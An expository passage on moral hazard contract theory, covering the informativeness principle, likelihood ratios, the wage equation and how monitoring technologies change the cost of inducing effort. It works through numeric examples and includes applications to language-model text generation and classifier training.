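# Monitoring and production in moral hazard: the informativeness principle and why it ranks monitoring technologies only partially

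## Hidden effort and pay that depends on signals

In economics, moral hazard is the problem of paying someone to do something that takes effort without being able to observe whether he does it. Shareholders cannot follow every decision of the manager who runs their company, and a car insurer does not know how carefully its customers drive. Economists call the party who pays the principal and the party who acts the agent, and by convention the principal is "she" and the agent "he". *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, quotes Adam Smith's complaint that company directors watch over other people's money less vigilantly than their own.

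The principal cannot base pay on the action itself, so she has to base it on signals of the action, such as sales figures or inspection reports. How much she has to pay depends on how good the signals are. Her monitoring technology is the rule that gives the probability of each signal under each action. Harris and Raviv (1979) used the term when they pointed out that the best contract depends on the technology available. The informativeness principle, the best-known result in the area, dates from the same year. Under this principle, an additional signal is worth including in a contract exactly when it carries information about the action that the existing signals lack. Comparing two technologies is harder when neither contains the other, and for many pairs, which one is better depends on the job.

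Hart and Holmstrom's *The theory of contracts* distinguishes moral hazard from adverse selection by when the two sides' information starts to differ. Under moral hazard it differs only after they sign the contract, whereas under adverse selection the agent already knows something important before signing, such as his own ability. The paper also distinguishes hidden action from hidden information, where the principal sees what an expert manager does but not the circumstances in which he does it. The theory of monitoring is mostly about hidden action.

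### An employer, a worker and a report

An employer hires a worker for a single period. He can work, which gives him a disutility of 20, or shirk, which gives him none. The employer never finds out which he did and sees only a good or bad report from a supervisor who checks on him occasionally. The report is good with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks, so he can get a bad report despite working or a good one despite shirking.

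The report has to be contractible, meaning that a court could establish what it was in a dispute. Effort can therefore count as hidden even when the employer sees it. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, if a court cannot verify an action the employer observes, she cannot make pay depend on it.

In general, write f(s | a) for the probability of signal s when the agent takes action a, t(s) for the payment after signal s, u for the agent's utility from money and c(a) for what the action costs him. A contract is a list of payments, one for each signal. The principal offers it, the agent accepts or refuses, he picks his action, the signal arrives and she pays. Suppose she wants him to take some particular action a. The participation constraint is the condition that he does at least as well by accepting the contract and taking that action as he would elsewhere, where his utility is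 ū:

Σₛ f(s | a) u(t(s)) − c(a) ≥ ū

The incentive constraint is the condition that, once he has accepted, no other action a′ suits him better:

Σₛ f(s | a) u(t(s)) − c(a) ≥ Σₛ f(s | a′) u(t(s)) − c(a′), for every a′

Holmström set up the problem in essentially this way in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), building on James Mirrlees, and textbooks have kept the form. Subtracting the disutility of effort from the utility of money means assuming that working harder does not change the agent's attitude to risk, and much of the theory depends on that assumption.

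In the running case, suppose the worker is risk neutral and his outside option is worth zero (ū = 0). If he gets g after a good report and b after a bad one, participation requires 0.8g + 0.2b ≥ 20. The incentive constraint is 0.8g + 0.2b − 20 ≥ 0.4g + 0.6b, which simplifies to g − b ≥ 50. Working raises his chance of a good report by 0.4, so a gap of 50 raises his expected pay by 20, which equals his cost of effort. A flat wage of any size fails the incentive constraint because he receives it whether or not he works.

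### Why hidden effort is expensive

If the employer could observe effort and prove it in court, she would pay 20 for work and nothing for shirking. Economists call this payment of 20 the first-best cost. When effort is hidden, the required payment is the lowest expected payment that satisfies both constraints. The agency cost is the required payment minus the first-best cost.

The agency cost can be zero. Suppose the employer pays the worker 30 after a good report and fines him 20 after a bad one. If he works, he receives 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20 on average, which covers his effort. If he shirks, he receives 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 20 = 0. He is willing to work, given the standard assumption that an indifferent worker does what the employer wants, and she pays no more than she would if she could see everything. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, prove this for two outcomes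 and mention that the employer can get the same result by selling the business to the worker for a fixed sum. He then keeps whatever the business earns, so he has a full incentive to work.

Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, states the benchmark more generally: with an agent who is neutral towards risk and no floor on payments, any action the principal can induce costs her only the first-best amount. But she may not be able to induce every action. If the report were good with the same probability whatever the worker did, no contract could make him do anything costly. Even an informative report can leave some actions impossible to induce. Suppose the worker can also imitate work, which costs him only 5, less than real work, and earns a good report with the same probability of 0.8. Whatever the fine for a bad report, his expected pay is the same for both,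 so he prefers the imitation to real work.

The benchmark breaks down when the worker has no savings and payments cannot fall below zero, a constraint called limited liability. He still needs a gap of 50 between good and bad reports, and the cheapest way to provide it without fines is to pay 50 after a good report and nothing after a bad one. Expected pay is now 0.8 × 50 = 40, which exceeds the cost of his effort by 20. Economists call this surplus a rent. He would have taken the job for less, but any cut in the bonus would make him shirk. The rent equals what a shirker would expect to collect by luck, 0.4 × 50, because working must leave him at least as well off as shirking. Laffont and Martimort show that the rent shrinks as the worker's wealth grows. Here, a worker who could lose 10 would keep a rent of 10, and one who could lose 20 would keep none.

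Risk aversion is expensive for a different reason. Take a worker who can pay fines but values each further unit of money less than the one before. A payment of 24 gives him 20 units of utility, a payment of 39 gives him 30, and a loss of 16 takes away 20. (These values come from Laffont and Martimort's illustrative utility function, with their measure of risk aversion set at 0.02.) If the employer could observe effort, she would pay him a flat 24. Since she cannot, a good report must give him 50 more units of utility than a bad one, and the cheapest way to do this is to pay him 39 after a good report and take 16 after a bad one. On average she pays 0.8 × 39 − 0.2 × 16 = 28.

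The extra 4 is a risk premium. It only compensates the risk-averse worker for the uncertainty in his pay, so the employer loses 4 and he is no better off. In this respect it is a worse kind of loss than the rent of 20 under limited liability, which goes to the worker. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) makes the related point that the principal ultimately pays for the extra risk the agent bears, because the agent will not sign unless she compensates him.

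### The likelihood ratio

How much trouble the two constraints cause depends on how sharply the signals separate working from shirking. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a signal under one action divided by its probability under another. With shirking on top, the report has these ratios:

| Report | Probability if he works | Probability if he shirks | Likelihood ratio |
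|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

A signal with a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. A bad report is three times as likely from a shirker as from a worker, so it is fairly strong evidence of shirking, while a good report is weaker evidence of work. Authors write the ratio differently. Holmström's lecture puts the probability under work in the numerator, which gives the reciprocal. Laffont and Martimort subtract the probability under shirking from the probability under work and divide the result by the probability under work, which gives one minus the ratio in the table.

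The ratio determines how much incentive a payment buys. Raising the bonus after a good report by 5 adds 4 to the expected pay of a man who works and 2 to that of a man who shirks, which widens the gap between them by 2. A fine of 5 after a bad report takes an average of 1 from the man who works and 3 from the man who shirks, so it also widens the gap by 2. But the fine changes the working man's expected pay by only a quarter as much as the bonus does. A worker who cannot pay fines is so expensive here because the employer cannot attach a penalty to the bad report, which is the strongest evidence. Holmström gave this interpretation in 1979, when he described the corresponding ratio for small changes in effort as a comparison of benefit with cost.

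Higher output is not always stronger evidence of effort. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, gives an example with three levels of output. From lowest to highest, their probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort. Dividing the low-effort probabilities by the high-effort ones gives likelihood ratios of 1.25, 4 and 0.2. The middle level is therefore the strongest evidence of low effort, and a principal who wants high effort should pay less for it than for the lowest level, which is nearly uninformative.

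Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract looks like an exercise in statistical inference, since the employer has nothing left to infer. She designed the contract so that the worker would work, and she knows his preferences, so she knows what he did before the report arrives. The probabilities under shirking still matter because she has to fix the payments before he acts, and they must make shirking worse for him than working. For the same reason, she must stick to the contract afterwards. Stole observes that once a risk-averse worker has done the work, both sides would gain by replacing his uncertain pay with a fixed sum. But a worker who expected them to do so would not have worked.

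At the extreme, a signal may be possible only when the agent shirks. The ratio is then infinite, and a large enough fine for that signal deters shirking at no cost, since an agent who works never pays it. Mirrlees showed that a principal can come close to this even when no result is impossible. If output is effort plus normally distributed noise, the ratio grows without limit as output falls, and a ruinous fine for extremely low output brings the required payment as close to the first-best cost as she likes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences remarks that legal contracts in modern societies do not look like this, and later work has mostly studied cases where such punishments are infeasible.

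Jeong and Aswani (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, also apply the statistical reading outside economics, to control engineering, where the signal is the whole path of a system's noisy output. In their model, effort and payment each have two possible levels, and the principal's decision becomes a statistical test of high effort against low.

When effort can take any value in a range, the incentive constraint consists of infinitely many inequalities, one for each other level the agent might choose. The first-order approach replaces them with one condition, that a small change in effort gains the agent nothing, Σₛ fₐ(s | a) u(t(s)) = c′(a), where fₐ is the rate at which the probability of a signal changes with effort. This condition can hold at an effort level that is not the agent's best, so anyone using the approach has to check the solution against the full constraint. Mirrlees found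 that the approach is not valid in general.

When effort is continuous, the score, fₐ/f, replaces the likelihood ratio. The score is the proportional change in a signal's probability as effort rises, so a positive score is evidence of more effort, whereas a likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence of shirking.

### Finding the cheapest contract, then choosing the action

The principal has to choose an action and a contract together. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, split this problem into two steps. The principal first finds the cheapest contract that induces each action. She then chooses the action that earns her the most after subtracting the cost of inducing it.

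They also made the search for the cheapest contract tractable without the first-order approach, by letting the principal choose the utility that the agent gets after each signal instead of the payment. Both constraints are then linear in these utilities. Her cost is convex in them, because a risk-averse agent needs more money for each further unit of utility than for the last. With linear constraints and a convex cost, a contract that no small adjustment can improve is the cheapest one. The method assumes that the agent's attitude to risk does not depend on his action, which is the assumption behind subtracting c(a) from u.

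Suppose that the employer earns 130 on average if the worker works and 100 if he shirks. Letting him shirk costs her nothing, so she can always keep 100. If she could observe effort, she would pay 20 and keep 110. With the risk-averse worker, she pays 28 and keeps 102, so she still gains 2 by inducing work. With the worker who has no savings, she would have to pay 40 and keep 90, so she lets him shirk, even though work would have produced 30 more and cost only 20. Laffont and Martimort find more generally that, with two effort levels, a principal who cannot observe effort induces it less often than one who can.

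The split is useful for studying monitoring because, as Xia points out, the principal's information affects only the cost of inducing each action. A better report might lower the 40 towards 20, but it would not change the 130 or the 100.

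## Separating what the principal earns from what she observes

In the running example, the employer earns 130 or 100 on average and pays according to a supervisor's report, so her earnings are separate from her evidence of effort. The classic model has no supervisor. The agent's effort produces a random output, which is both the money to be divided and the principal's only evidence of effort. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, call this the dual role of the outcome. This keeps the model compact but makes the value of better monitoring hard to isolate, because the evidence cannot improve unless the output changes too.

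### The classic model and its wage equation

Early papers treated output as the joint result of effort and luck. For example, Harris and Raviv's *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (1979) wrote output as x = X(a, θ), where a is effort and θ is a random event outside the agent's control. Mirrlees left θ out and let effort directly determine the probability density of output, f(x | a). If output is effort plus normally distributed noise, choosing an effort level amounts to choosing the mean of a normal distribution. Holmstrom adopted this formulation and noted that any model with an explicit θ can be rewritten without it, although the reverse is not always true.

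Suppose the principal is risk neutral and the agent is risk averse. She chooses an effort level a and a payment t(x) for each output to maximize

∫ [x − t(x)] f(x | a) dx

subject to the participation constraint and the first-order condition for effort, written with integrals because output is continuous:

∫ u(t(x)) f(x | a) dx − c(a) ≥ ū

∫ u(t(x)) fₐ(x | a) dx = c′(a)

The density f determines the average revenue and the average payment, and its response to effort, fₐ, determines the agent's incentive.

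To find the cheapest contract, attach a price to each constraint, λ to participation and μ to incentives. (These are Lagrange multipliers.) Now consider a small increase in the payment at one particular output x. Per unit, it costs the principal f, because she makes the payment with that probability. It also gives the agent u′f more expected utility, which is worth λu′f to her, and changes his incentive by u′fₐ, which is worth μu′fₐ. At the best contract the cost equals the benefit, so f = λu′f + μu′fₐ. Dividing by u′f gives the wage equation:

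1/u′(t(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x | a)/f(x | a)

The left side is the money it takes to give the agent one more unit of utility when he is already paid t(x). For a risk-averse agent, this amount rises with pay, so a higher right side means higher pay. On the right, λ is what it would cost the principal if the agent's outside option improved by one unit of utility, and μ is what it would cost her if he needed one more unit of incentive. The last factor is the score, without which pay would be the same at every output.

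The running example with the risk-averse worker has two effort levels, so one minus the likelihood ratio replaces the score, as in Holmström's lecture. It equals 0.5 for a good report and −2 for a bad one. Under the utility function used earlier, 1/u′ is 1.6 at the payment of 39 and 0.6 at the fine of 16. Solving 1.6 = λ + 0.5μ and 0.6 = λ − 2μ gives λ = 1.4 and μ = 0.4. The required payment would therefore rise by 1.4 per unit of utility if the worker's outside option improved slightly, and by 0.4 per unit if shirking became slightly more pleasant and nothing else changed.

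Pay rewards evidence of effort only if μ, the multiplier on the incentive constraint, is positive. Stole gives a short proof, due to Jewitt, that it is. Probabilities sum to one at every effort level, so the score averages zero and the average of 1/u′ is λ. If we multiply the wage equation by u(t(x)), take the average and use the incentive condition, we find that the covariance between u and 1/u′ equals μc′(a). Both u and 1/u′ rise with the payment, so their covariance is positive whenever pay varies. Pay has to vary to induce more than minimal effort, and c′(a) is positive, so μ must be positive.

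### Pay follows the evidence

The money value of x does not appear in the wage equation because one more unit of pay costs the principal one unit whatever the output is worth. Output affects pay only through the score, which measures the evidence that output provides about effort.

In car insurance, how much an accident costs the insurer can be unrelated to how strongly it indicates carelessness. Suppose that careful driving cuts the chance of an accident from 0.2 to 0.1 but has no effect on how bad an accident is. An accident of any size is twice as likely from a careless driver as from a careful one, so a wrecked car and a dented door are equally strong evidence of carelessness, though the wrecked car costs the insurer far more. Holmstrom showed that a risk-neutral insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for any accident and pay for the rest of the damage. The deductible gives the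 driver a reason to be careful, and making him bear more of a large loss would add risk without adding incentive.

The agent can even be paid less for more valuable output, as in Stole's example with three levels of output. In Holmström's version, a business has good times and bad times, and output clusters around a different level in each. An output slightly below the good-times level suggests that times were good and the agent slacked, while a smaller output slightly above the bad-times level suggests that times were bad and he worked hard. The best contract therefore pays more for the smaller output. Holmström finds this empirically implausible. He also notes that the model cannot explain why piece rates are so common, since the jobs that use them are unlikely to have similar likelihood ratios.

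The value of output matters again if the principal is risk averse. The numerator on the left side then becomes her marginal utility from what she keeps, x − t(x), and pay depends partly on how the two sides share risk. Limits on payments can also make the value of output matter. Holmstrom caps the agent's pay at the principal's wealth plus the output, so a more valuable output can fund a bonus that a less valuable one could not.

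### One change, two effects

The value of output does not appear in the wage equation, but the probabilities of output determine both expected revenue and the evidence about effort. Suppose the employer's averages of 130 and 100 come from a project that is worth 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.65 if the worker works and 0.5 if he shirks. With no supervisor, the employer can pay only on success. If the worker is risk-neutral and has no savings, she needs a bonus of 20/0.15, or about 133, so the required payment is 0.65 × 133, or about 87 on average.

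Now she buys a machine that raises the chance of success to 0.8 if he works and leaves it at 0.5 if he shirks. Her average revenue from work rises by 30, to 160. The required payment falls by 33, to 53, because success is now better evidence of work. Her profit from inducing work rises by 63, more than half of it from better monitoring.

A different machine might raise the chance of success by 0.15 whether he works or not, to 0.8 and 0.65. Revenue from work again rises by 30. But the bonus still has to be 133, and he now collects it more often, so the expected payment he requires rises by 20, to 107. Her profit from inducing work therefore rises by only 10. Both machines raise his output equally when he works, but the first lowers the expected payment needed to induce effort, while this one raises it.

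Harris and Raviv, and Holmstrom, let the principal observe a second signal in addition to output, so what she observes is no longer limited to what she earns. Harris and Raviv call this signal a monitor, a random variable whose distribution depends on the agent's action. These models can be used to study the value of extra evidence. But output remains observable and contractible in them, so a change in production still changes the principal's total evidence.

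### Signals that depend on the action

Babichenko and colleagues completely separate what the principal earns from what she observes. Each action has a cost and an expected income for the principal, and a table called the information structure gives the probability of each signal under each action. She bases pay on the signals and never has to observe the income. This fits a long project where some evidence about the work is available immediately but its quality becomes clear only at the end.

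With income and costs fixed, one can ask which actions and payoffs are possible under some information structure when the principal chooses her best contract in response. One reason to ask is that a regulator or other planner may be able to decide what she observes.

Their main theorem covers a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. An action's surplus is its expected income minus its cost. The agent can always do nothing, which costs him nothing and earns the principal nothing. Action 1 is the least costly of the other actions, with ties broken in favor of the highest expected income. Whatever the signals are, the principal can get action 1 with a flat payment equal to its cost, so she is guaranteed at least its surplus or zero, whichever is larger. Some information structure brings about an action if and only if the action's surplus is at least this guarantee. The expected payment can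 then be anything from the action's cost up to its expected income minus the guarantee.

In the running example, shirking is action 1. It yields a surplus of 100, which is the employer's guarantee, and work yields 130 − 20 = 110. Some information structure can therefore bring about work, with a required payment anywhere from 20 to 30. If the required payment were more than 30, the employer would let the worker shirk, as she does under the actual report, which requires a payment of 40.

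The proof constructs an information structure with two signals, high and low. The target action and anything more costly always produce the high signal, and cheaper actions produce it with some probability p. In the running example, the bonus for a high signal has to be 20/(1 − p), and the worker always receives it if he works. If p is zero, the signal reveals shirking perfectly and the bonus is 20. If p is 0.2, the bonus is 25 and the worker keeps a rent of 5. If p is one third, the bonus is 30 and his rent is 10. If p is slightly higher than that, the employer gives up on inducing work and the rent disappears. So a planner who cared only about the worker would choose the noisiest signal at which the employer still induces work.

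The theorem changes under other assumptions. If payments can be negative, the same actions are possible but the agent never gets a rent, because the principal could take it away by lowering every payment by the same amount. If the agent is risk averse, the money that compensates him for an action replaces its cost. The range of possible payoffs is also wider, because noisy signals can expose him to risk that benefits neither side.

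These results assume that the planner can choose any information structure, including one under which a man who works never gets a bad signal. A real supervisor may be unable to provide anything like that. The theorem shows what information could achieve in principle, but to compare the monitoring technologies that are actually available, one still has to calculate the required payment under each.

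### Signals that depend on the result

In Xia's model, the evidence is about what the action led to. The action determines the probability of each state, meaning a true performance outcome that matters to the principal. A separate experiment, such as an accounting system, then turns the state into a signal that she can contract on. If p(ω | a) is the probability of state ω under action a, and E(s | ω) is the probability of signal s in that state, the probability of a signal under an action is

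f(s | a) = Σ_ω p(ω | a) E(s | ω)

The classic model is the special case in which the experiment reveals the state exactly. Keeping the experiment separate lets Xia change only the information and rank experiments on that basis.

In Xia's example, a project has two possible outcomes, left and right. The worker chooses the probability a of the right outcome at a cost of a², and the firm wants him to choose a = 1. He is risk neutral and payments cannot be negative. At a = 1 the marginal cost of effort is 2, so his expected pay has to be 2 higher after the right outcome than after the left. If the firm could observe the outcome, it would pay 2 for the right one and nothing for the left.

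Suppose instead that the firm's measure identifies the outcome correctly 70% of the time. The firm then has to pay a bonus of 5 whenever the measure indicates right, which costs 3.5 on average. Another measure gives no information half the time and is correct 80% of the time otherwise. It requires a larger bonus, about 6.7, but the worker receives the bonus with probability only 0.4, so the average cost is about 2.7. The worker's effort, the outcome and its value to the firm are the same in all three cases, so the differences in cost come entirely from monitoring.

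The two models separate monitoring from production at different points. In the model of Babichenko and colleagues, signals depend directly on the action, so a machine that raises income can leave the evidence unchanged. In Xia's model, a machine that changes the probabilities of the outcomes also changes the probabilities of the signals, even if the accounting system stays the same. Only the value of each outcome can change without affecting the evidence. Xia's model also covers direct supervision if we treat each action as leading with certainty to its own state, since the experiment is then a report on the action itself.

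### Changing one thing at a time

The employer's project in the earlier example is worth 200 if it succeeds. If the result arrives years after the worker has left, the employer has to base pay on the supervisor's report, so the required payment for work is still 40.

If success becomes worth 400, her average revenue doubles to 260 from work and 200 from shirking. The worker's cost of effort and the report's probabilities stay the same, so the required payment is still 40. If success is still worth 200 but a more attentive supervisor gives a shirker a good report with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, working raises the chance of a good report from 0.2 to 0.8. A bonus of about 33 is then enough, and the required payment falls to about 27 while revenue does not change.

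| | Revenue from work | Required payment for work | Profit from work | Profit from shirking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 130 | 40 | 90 | 100 |
| Success worth twice as much | 260 | 40 | 220 | 200 |
| Better report | 130 | 27 | 103 | 100 |

Either change makes it worthwhile for the principal to induce work, one by raising what she earns from it and the other by lowering the cost of inducing it.

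When effort is continuous, the best effort changes gradually with the value of output. In an example of Holmstrom's, a machine runs for an exponentially distributed time x before it breaks down, and the repairman's effort a is the average running time. Each unit of running time is worth 1 to the owner, and the repairman gets utility 2√t from a payment of t and disutility a² from effort. Holmstrom finds a best effort of 0.5 and a best contract that pays (x/2 + ¼)², which averages 0.31. If running time becomes worth twice as much and the repairman's outside option stays the same, this contract is still the cheapest way to induce an effort of 0.5. But the owner now prefers an effort of about 0.67, which requires average pay of 0.56. Pay therefore rises with the value of output, even though the payment required for each level of effort has not changed.

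## How a signal determines the required payment

The supervisor's report has only two grades, which leaves the employer little choice about what to reward. Suppose that he now divides good reports into excellent and satisfactory ones:

| Report | Probability if he works | Probability if he shirks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Satisfactory | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
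| Poor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

If the employer ignores the difference between excellent and satisfactory, she has the same information as in the old report, which was good with probability 0.8 or 0.4. Whether the new grade saves her money depends on the worker's attitude to risk and on the limits on pay.

Work costs the agent c and shirking costs him nothing. Signal s has probability pₛ if he works and qₛ if he shirks, and its likelihood ratio is ℓₛ = qₛ/pₛ. Every signal can occur when he works, so the ratios are all finite.

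### A risk-neutral worker who cannot be fined

Take a risk-neutral worker whose outside option is worth zero, and suppose that payments cannot be negative. The participation constraint then takes care of itself. A worker who accepts the contract and shirks cannot lose anything, so a contract that makes work at least as good as shirking is also worth accepting. The employer therefore minimizes Σₛ pₛt(s) subject only to the incentive constraint:

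Σₛ (pₛ − qₛ) t(s) ≥ c

Let mₛ = pₛt(s) be the amount she expects to spend on signal s when he works. Since qₛ = ℓₛpₛ, the constraint becomes

Σₛ (1 − ℓₛ) mₛ ≥ c

One unit of expected spending on signal s buys 1 − ℓₛ units of incentive. On an excellent report it buys 0.75 and on a satisfactory report 0.25. On a poor report it buys −2, because the money goes mostly to shirkers. No signal buys more than the one with the lowest ratio, so she should spend everything on that signal. Call its ratio the extreme ratio, ℓ_min. The required payment is

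c / (1 − ℓ_min)

With c = 20, she pays 66.7 for an excellent report and nothing otherwise. Her expected payment is 20/0.75, or about 26.7, compared with 40 under the two-grade report, which had an extreme ratio of 0.5. She pays nothing for a satisfactory report, even though it is evidence of work, because the same money buys three times as much incentive when paid for an excellent one.

How often the rewarded signal occurs does not appear in the formula. Compare a report that is high with probability 0.8 after work and 0.2 after shirking with a stricter one that is high with probability 0.4 after work and 0.05 after shirking:

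| | First report | Stricter report |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a high report | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Bonus for a high report | 1.67c | 2.86c |
| Expected pay if he works | 1.33c | 1.14c |
| Expected pay if he shirks | 0.33c | 0.14c |

The stricter report rewards work half as often but still costs the employer less. She can make up for a rarer bonus by making it larger, and a risk-neutral worker does not mind the added risk. However, she must still pay a rent equal to what a shirker would expect to collect by luck. Under the first report, a shirker wins the bonus a quarter as often as someone who works, and under the stricter one only an eighth as often, so the rent is smaller.

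The two-signal construction of Babichenko and colleagues is a special case. The extreme ratio there is p, the shirker's chance of a high signal, so the bonus is c/(1 − p).

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) derives the same formula for a firm that sells text written by a language model. The firm can secretly use a cheaper model than the customer wants, and the customer pays according to an automatic quality score. In the paper's terms, ℓ is the ratio of false positives to true positives. For programming tasks that a model either passes or fails, the paper calculates the pay needed to make the firm use the largest of three models. The required pay was higher for the easier of two sets of tasks. All the models did better on the easier set, but the largest model's lead over the others was smaller, so a pass was weaker evidence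 that the firm had used the largest model.

Their result also covers an agent who has several ways to shirk. If each saves him the same amount, the relevant ratio is the chance of being paid after shirking divided by the chance of being paid after work, taking whichever form of shirking is most likely to be paid. The employer may then have to reward several signals. Suppose a cleaner looks after a kitchen and a bathroom, and skipping either saves him c. An inspector visits one of them at random and finds it clean with probability 0.8 if he cleaned it and 0.2 if he did not. A bonus for a clean kitchen does nothing to get the bathroom cleaned, so the employer needs a bonus for each. Skipping a room lowers the chance of its bonus from 0.4 to 0.1, so each bonus has to be 3.33c. The cleaner who does both rooms collects one of them with probability 0.8, for an expected payment of 2.67c. The formula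 gives the same answer, since a cleaner who skips one room is still paid with probability 0.5, and c/(1 − 0.5/0.8) = 2.67c. (These bonuses are also just enough to stop him from skipping both rooms.)

### A cap on pay

Putting all the pay on the best signal can require a very large bonus. Suppose that the employer cannot pay more than B after any signal, perhaps because she has a fixed budget. To give the worker as much incentive as possible, she would pay B after every signal that is more likely if he works and nothing after the others. His gain from working would then be

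B × Σ (pₛ − qₛ), summed over the signals with pₛ > qₛ

This sum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV. One can also calculate it as half the sum of |pₛ − qₛ| over all signals, because whatever probability some signals gain when he works, others lose. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no signal can occur under both actions. The employer can induce work only if

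c ≤ B × TV

For the three-grade report, TV is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so with c = 20 the cap must be at least 50. The two-grade report also has a TV of 0.4. At this minimum cap, the employer must pay the full 50 for both excellent and satisfactory reports, so telling them apart doesn't help her.

With a looser cap, she pays B for the signal with the lowest ratio, then moves to the next lowest, and stops when the worker has enough incentive. If the cap is 60, she pays 60 for an excellent report, which provides 18 of the 20 units of incentive she needs, and 20 for a satisfactory report, which provides the other 2. Her expected payment is 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 32. It would be 26.7 with any cap above 66.7, and it rises to 40 as the cap falls to 50. So TV determines whether she can induce work at all, but the expected payment under a looser cap also depends on the individual ratios.

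The formula for the smallest workable cap, c/TV, comes from *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023), which also shows that it is equivalent to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests. Someone who guesses from the signal whether the agent worked can mistake a shirker for a worker or a worker for a shirker. The lemma implies that the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least 1 − TV, and that guessing whichever action makes the signal more likely achieves this minimum. In the example, a shirker gets an excellent or satisfactory report with probability 0.4 and a worker gets a poor one with probability 0.2, so the error probabilities add up to 0.6. The signals that lead to a guess of "work" are the same ones that earn the full payment at the smallest cap. Jeong, Aswani and colleagues use the same lemma to show that the principal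 in their control-engineering model should make the higher of her two payments when the likelihood ratio favors high effort strongly enough.

Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld applied their results to a client who hires a provider to train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. The provider's hidden effort is the number of training examples he buys, and the signal is the number of test cases the classifier gets right. The client needed a smaller budget when she used more test cases, because a larger test measures accuracy more precisely. The researchers also compared two training methods, a neural network and one based on decision trees, on images of handwritten digits. Both needed about 23,000 examples to reach 94% accuracy, so the provider's cost was the same, but the decision trees required a much larger budget. At 74% accuracy, both needed 362 examples, and the decision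 trees required the smaller budget. The budgets differed because the two methods' test scores differed in how well they distinguished the target effort from lower ones.

An employer who wants the lowest expected payment will generally choose a different contract from one who wants the lowest maximum payment. In a study of text generation, Saig and colleagues calculated both contracts for a firm that could answer questions with a large language model or one of two smaller ones. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and pay could not fall as the grade rose. The contract with the lowest expected payment rewarded only the best answers. It cost $4.19 on average per million tokens (the word fragments in which such models produce text) and at most $10.60. The contract with the lowest maximum payment cost $4.73 on average and at most $6.16.

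### A risk-averse worker

Now suppose that the worker is risk averse and that his utility from a payment t is √t. His outside option is worth ū, and for the moment assume that the rule against negative payments makes no difference. The costs c and ū are in units of utility. As in Grossman and Hart's method, let the employer choose the utility vₛ he gets after each signal, which costs her vₛ². She minimizes Σₛ pₛvₛ² subject to

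Σₛ pₛvₛ ≥ ū + c (participation)

Σₛ pₛ(1 − ℓₛ)vₛ ≥ c (incentives)

Attaching the multipliers λ and μ gives the Lagrangian

Σₛ pₛvₛ² + λ[ū + c − Σₛ pₛvₛ] + μ[c − Σₛ pₛ(1 − ℓₛ)vₛ]

At the minimum, its derivative with respect to each vₛ is zero, so 2pₛvₛ = λpₛ + μpₛ(1 − ℓₛ), or

vₛ = λ/2 + (μ/2)(1 − ℓₛ)

This is the wage equation again, since 1/u′ is 2√t here. To find the multipliers, note that the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 when he works, because Σₛ pₛℓₛ = Σₛ qₛ = 1. The term 1 − ℓₛ therefore averages zero. Its variance, which is also the variance of the likelihood ratio under work, is

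χ² = Σₛ pₛ(ℓₛ − 1)²

Statisticians call this quantity the chi-squared divergence. Taking the average of vₛ and using the participation constraint gives λ/2 = ū + c. Multiplying vₛ by 1 − ℓₛ, taking the average and using the incentive constraint gives μχ²/2 = c. Both multipliers are positive, so both constraints hold with equality, and the cheapest contract is

vₛ = ū + c + (c/χ²)(1 − ℓₛ)

The expected payment is the average of vₛ², which equals the square of the average of vₛ plus its variance:

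(ū + c)² + c²/χ²

The first term is the first-best cost and the second is the agency cost. The worker has an incentive to work only if his utility varies with the evidence, and with this utility function each unit of variance in his utility costs the principal one unit of money. If the likelihood ratio varies a lot, pay needs to respond only slightly to the evidence to give him that incentive.

For the two-grade report, χ² = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. With c = 2 and ū = 3, the worker gets 6 units of utility from pay after a good report and 1 after a bad one, so the employer pays him 36 or 1. Her expected payment is 29, of which 4 is agency cost. If he works, his expected utility is 5 from pay minus 2 for effort, or 3. If he shirks, it is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, so he is indifferent.

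The three-grade report has a χ² of 1.05, which lowers the agency cost only to 3.8. The employer pays about 41 for an excellent report, 30 for a satisfactory one and 1.4 for a poor one. She no longer ties all the incentive pay to the best signal, because that would expose the worker to too much risk. The poor report alone accounts for 0.8 of the variance of 1.05, so most of the incentive comes from the threat of low pay, and distinguishing excellent from satisfactory work adds little.

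### When the floor makes a difference

That threat depends on how far pay can fall. The contract above is feasible only if vₛ is not negative after the worst signal, the one with the highest ratio ℓ_max:

ū + c ≥ (c/χ²)(ℓ_max − 1)

The floor is then slack, meaning that removing it would not change the contract. This requires an outside option of at least c with the two-grade report, but only about 0.9c with the three-grade report. A worker with good alternatives has to be paid well on average, so the employer can cut his pay after a bad report without going below the floor.

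Suppose instead that ū = 0 and c = 2. With the two-grade report, the formula would give the worker a utility of −2 after a bad report, which no payment can do. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, solve the case with the same utility function, a floor of zero and no participation constraint. The required payment is

c² / Σₛ pₛ max{0, 1 − ℓₛ}²

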